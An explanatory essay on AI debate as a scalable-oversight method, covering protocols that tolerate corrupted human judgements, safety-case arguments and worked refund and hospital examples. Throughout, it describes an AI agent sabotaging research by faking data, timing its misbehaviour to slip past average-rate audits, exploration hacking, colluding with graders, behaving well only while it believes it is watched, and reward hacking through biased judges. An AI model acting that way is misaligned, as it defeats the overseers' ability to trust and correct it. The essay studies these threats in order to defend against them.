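*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) is the most direct attempt to design an oversight method for labels of which a minority are corrupted. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at AISI, assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. He changes the rules of AI debate so that a winning argument cannot depend on the wrong answers.

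### Debate with an allowance for human error

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that people cannot judge on their own. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a person picks the winner, and training rewards that system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system, Alice, that has written a large change to a program. Her opponent, Bob, claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes a single step, and they continue until the judge only has to look up which version of a library is installed.

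Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can solve a problem, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion gates, that is 33 bits. But because the outcome depends on so few bits, one mistaken answer can reverse it.

A debate follows one path through a much larger procedure that would consider every argument and counterargument and ask people to judge each final point. Irving has pointed out that systematic human bias can lead even the full procedure to wrong answers. He worries in particular about organisations that plan to use such methods on automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

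His error-tolerant version works as follows:

1. Alice states an answer and has to defend it.
2. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks some possible questions as ones that people would get wrong.
3. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of an agreed distribution of questions.
4. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other.
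5. Alice wins only if her conclusion still holds.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her answer still succeeds under every set of errors on an ε fraction of questions. Bob has the same powers as a label-only adversary, but the developer gave them to him deliberately.

Suppose Alice can cite 60 separate human judgements and Bob is allowed to overwrite five. If any 40 of the 60 are enough to support her conclusion, she still wins. If her conclusion depends on all 60, as in a chain of reasoning where every step must hold, Bob can defeat her by overwriting one.

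### Which questions does ε refer to?

The fraction ε is undefined until the developer chooses a distribution of questions. Irving considers two candidates, the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters end up asking them. The two may differ greatly. If people are wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions, and debaters ask exactly those questions 500 times as often, people will be wrong on half of what the debaters ask. The developer can observe the debaters' questions, but she still has to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

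Bob's classifier is also too large to write down, since it has to give a verdict on every possible question. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters know what they are debating. Whenever the debate reaches a question for a person, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets Cliff so that its verdicts cannot depend on earlier ones. She also tests Cliff on random questions to check that it rejects at most a fraction ε.

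Cliff may have to work out a great deal before anyone knows where the debate will lead. Irving would like to build the classifier gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how, because different branches can contain overlapping questions. Debaters with limited computing power can consider only sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving expects some useful guarantee to remain for them, but he is not confident.

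In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. Irving replied that for some questions, the developer can pay for larger teams with more expertise and time to produce better answers, then compare the ordinary answers with those. Otherwise, Irving wrote, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its tasks, then lower it slightly.

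Expert teams help only if they don't share the raters' mistakes. Raising ε until progress stops shows how much error the protocol can tolerate, which may be less than people make. If people are wrong on 2% of questions and the system becomes useless when ε is above 1%, no setting of ε is both safe and useful. Irving himself was unenthusiastic about raising ε this way.

Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program eventually stops. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers, so Bob can reject them all. The same could happen with people. If ε is 0.1%, Bob can mark 1,000 of a million possible questions. If Alice's whole case rests on 50 human answers, he can replace them all, just as a targeted poisoner aims all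 its corrupted examples at one test case.

Irving's reply to Dai did not address this objection. In a discussion of its research agenda, UK AISI describes a protocol that would report uncertainty whenever some choice of the ε fraction could reverse the answer. That avoids a false conclusion, but the system might report uncertainty on every specialised question. The developer could instead apply the limit to each topic separately, so that with 50 relevant answers and an ε of 2%, Bob could replace only one. She would then have to assume that people are wrong at most 2% of the time on every topic, a much stronger claim than an average of 2% across topics.

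### Arguments that do not hinge on one answer

Debate can fail even when people judge perfectly. In 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims. The opponent may know that one of them is false but be unable to tell which.

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob instead gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice has to pick one that he got wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. The protocol requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not reverse the conclusion. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The proof of safety covers the average question, not every question. A later version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused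 by a wrong definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol whose guarantee holds for every individual question. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of the 99 papers on a subject, 66 of them, are correct and support her. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of hitting a false one. The debate then moves to that paper, and Alice has to break her claim about it into smaller claims.

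If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her, one false example would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

To measure sensitivity, the protocol gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. It is 66/17, or about 4, when Alice cites 66 papers, and 50 when she cites 50 papers. Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

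If the sensitivity is at most 4 at each of three levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and 300 debates expose it with 99% probability. Checking every branch would take 99³ (about 970,000) human judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions.

The theorem assumes that the human answer at the end of each debate is correct. If people get a share ε of these final questions wrong, an honest Alice may lose a share ε of her debates, while a dishonest Alice may lose as little as 1/64 − ε of hers. Once ε reaches 1/128, or about 0.8%, the developer can no longer tell the two apart by how often they lose. With five levels, this happens once ε reaches about 0.05%.

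*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the need for a second debater. Suppose a model reaches its conclusion by answering 10,000 smaller questions, and the conclusion would stay the same if any 1% of the answers changed. The model commits to all its answers with a cryptographic code that prevents later changes, and proves that they lead to the conclusion. The developer then has people check 300 randomly chosen answers. As in an audit of grades, finding no errors gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of all the answers are false, in which case the conclusion is right.

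Human mistakes count toward the same allowance. If people get 0.5% of the questions wrong, the model's false answers can safely make up only another 0.5%, and the developer needs about 600 checks. The method also cannot help with a conclusion that depends on every answer, because the developer would have to check them all.

These protocols favour conclusions supported by plenty of evidence. But that evidence may be correlated, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

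### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show in one concrete setting. An AI company runs a slightly superhuman research agent in an offline datacentre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they analyse is that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking data. The argument has four main claims:

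1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps this share below a limit τ.
4. An agent with an error rate of τ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The limit τ applies to the agent's own errors, whereas ε applies to the judgements that trained it.

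The argument aims at correct behaviour in most cases, so it works only in what Christiano in 2021 called low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Suppose one decision can lose at most v, the developer retrains the model after every k decisions, and the training signal leaves an error rate of τ. The total loss over T decisions is then at most of order

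vk√T + vτT.

With k = 10, τ = 0.1% and a million decisions, the first term contributes about 1% of v to the average loss per decision and the second about 0.1%, ignoring constants. The first contribution shrinks as the model makes more decisions, but the second does not.

In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do unacceptable damage. An error rate of 0.1% over a million consequential actions means 1,000 expected errors, and later retraining does not undo them.

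To show that their setting is low-stakes, Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions the agent would need for successful sabotage. Suppose it needs ten, and it takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that chooses when to misbehave could act perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. UK AISI describes strategic control of failures as the worst case for safety. The company therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which an average over many runs does not provide.

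The company also runs several debates on each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. As with majority votes, extra debates don't help against a flaw that fools the judges every time.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. They expect reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts, and they do not yet know how to guarantee that a model has explored its best strategies in training.

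### Five premises

The same argument applies to other oversight methods. In general form, it has five premises:

1. The corruption rate ε is below a stated limit on the relevant distribution.
2. The adversary is no stronger than the theorem assumes.
3. The training method attains the theorem's bound.
4. Deployment stays close to training.
5. Each remaining error is tolerable.

To establish a limit on ε, the developer needs to audit a random sample of the questions her system puts to raters and compare the raters' answers with trustworthy ones. Too many errors would refute the limit, as would evidence that the system can push the error rate above it.

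*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) shows that debaters can influence judges in this way. The researchers had language models debate detective puzzles with known solutions, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical rewrite may have less effect. However, training a debater to win would also select for arguments that sway judges.

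The developer has to measure ε separately for each judge. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

A safety claim would need evidence of what the adversary can see, change and coordinate. Access logs, random assignment of answers to raters, and isolation between runs help establish these limits. A break-in to the database of grades would refute the assumption that the adversary is oblivious. If the adversary wants to cause an error on one chosen case, the bounds on average error do not apply, and the claim has to rely on the much weaker bounds for targeted poisoning.

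Debate also requires the two debaters to be similar in ability. Irving expects that a much stronger debater could use arguments that its opponent cannot defend against. Buhl and colleagues add that an AI system that stands in for human judges might collude with the system it grades.

The developer can partly test whether training attains the bound by checking that further training brings little improvement. The developer can also freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, in which Alice deliberately avoids good strategies during training. A much better strategy that training missed would refute the premise that training attains the bound.

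In the most encouraging experiment so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

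This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Training had succeeded in teaching the critic to win under the judge's actual scoring, so more effective training helps only if the judge's errors are also under control.

Most theory of debate is about which problems a judge could settle with ideal debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on learning instead.

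To show that deployment stays close to training, the developer can repeat her audits and monitor the density ratio, which limits how common known mistakes can become. She can also keep training the model, but AISI notes that this limits only the average regret, so individual errors can still occur. The premise could fail if the model meets an unfamiliar kind of task, or if it behaves well only while it believes it is in training.

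*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, developers use the safety case to help reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A developer following that practice would re-examine the safety case whenever the model, the raters or the tasks changed.

Whether the remaining errors are tolerable depends mostly on what the model is allowed to do. A limit on the damage from any one action is good evidence that they are tolerable, and so is a reliable way to reverse that damage. They are not tolerable if one plausible action would have unacceptable consequences, or if a small set of actions that the model could coordinate would. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging severe errors than when judging minor ones. If so, the errors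 that survive training would be mostly harmless, but a developer would need evidence that this is true of her own raters.

### Refunds and deleted records

Suppose a shop lets a model decide a million refund requests a month, none for more than £20. Order records later show whether each decision was right, and the shop checks 300 random decisions a day. One day, customers discover a phrase that makes the model approve false claims, and it affects 1% of that day's 33,000 decisions. The audit has a 95% chance of catching at least one of these false claims. By then the shop has lost at most about £6,700, and it can block the phrase.

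The shop makes 9,000 checks in a month. If nine of them reveal errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.17%. At that rate, about 1,700 decisions would be wrong, and they would cost at most £35,000.

All five premises are plausible here, but the shop hardly needs the theorems because its audits measure the deployed model's errors directly, whatever caused them. The theory is still useful as a warning that most of the errors could fall on one small group of customers, so the shop should audit such groups separately.

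Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year on a hospital's computers, and ten of them permanently delete patient records. At an overall error rate of 0.1%, all ten deletions could be wrong. To keep the yearly chance of a wrong deletion to about 1%, the hospital needs an error rate of at most 0.1% on deletions alone. To show this, it would have to check about 3,000 deletions and find no errors, which would take about 300 years. The hospital could stage test deletions, but the agent might recognise them and behave differently.

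A guarantee about average error would give the same assurance only if it limited errors to one in 100 million. With an error floor of 2ε, the training data could then contain at most one bad grade in 200 million.

The hospital can change the agent's powers more easily than it can gather this evidence. If it keeps deleted records for 90 days, staff can reverse a wrong deletion. A person can also easily review ten requests a year. For irreversible actions, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the agent acts, though they do not expect this to be enough on its own.
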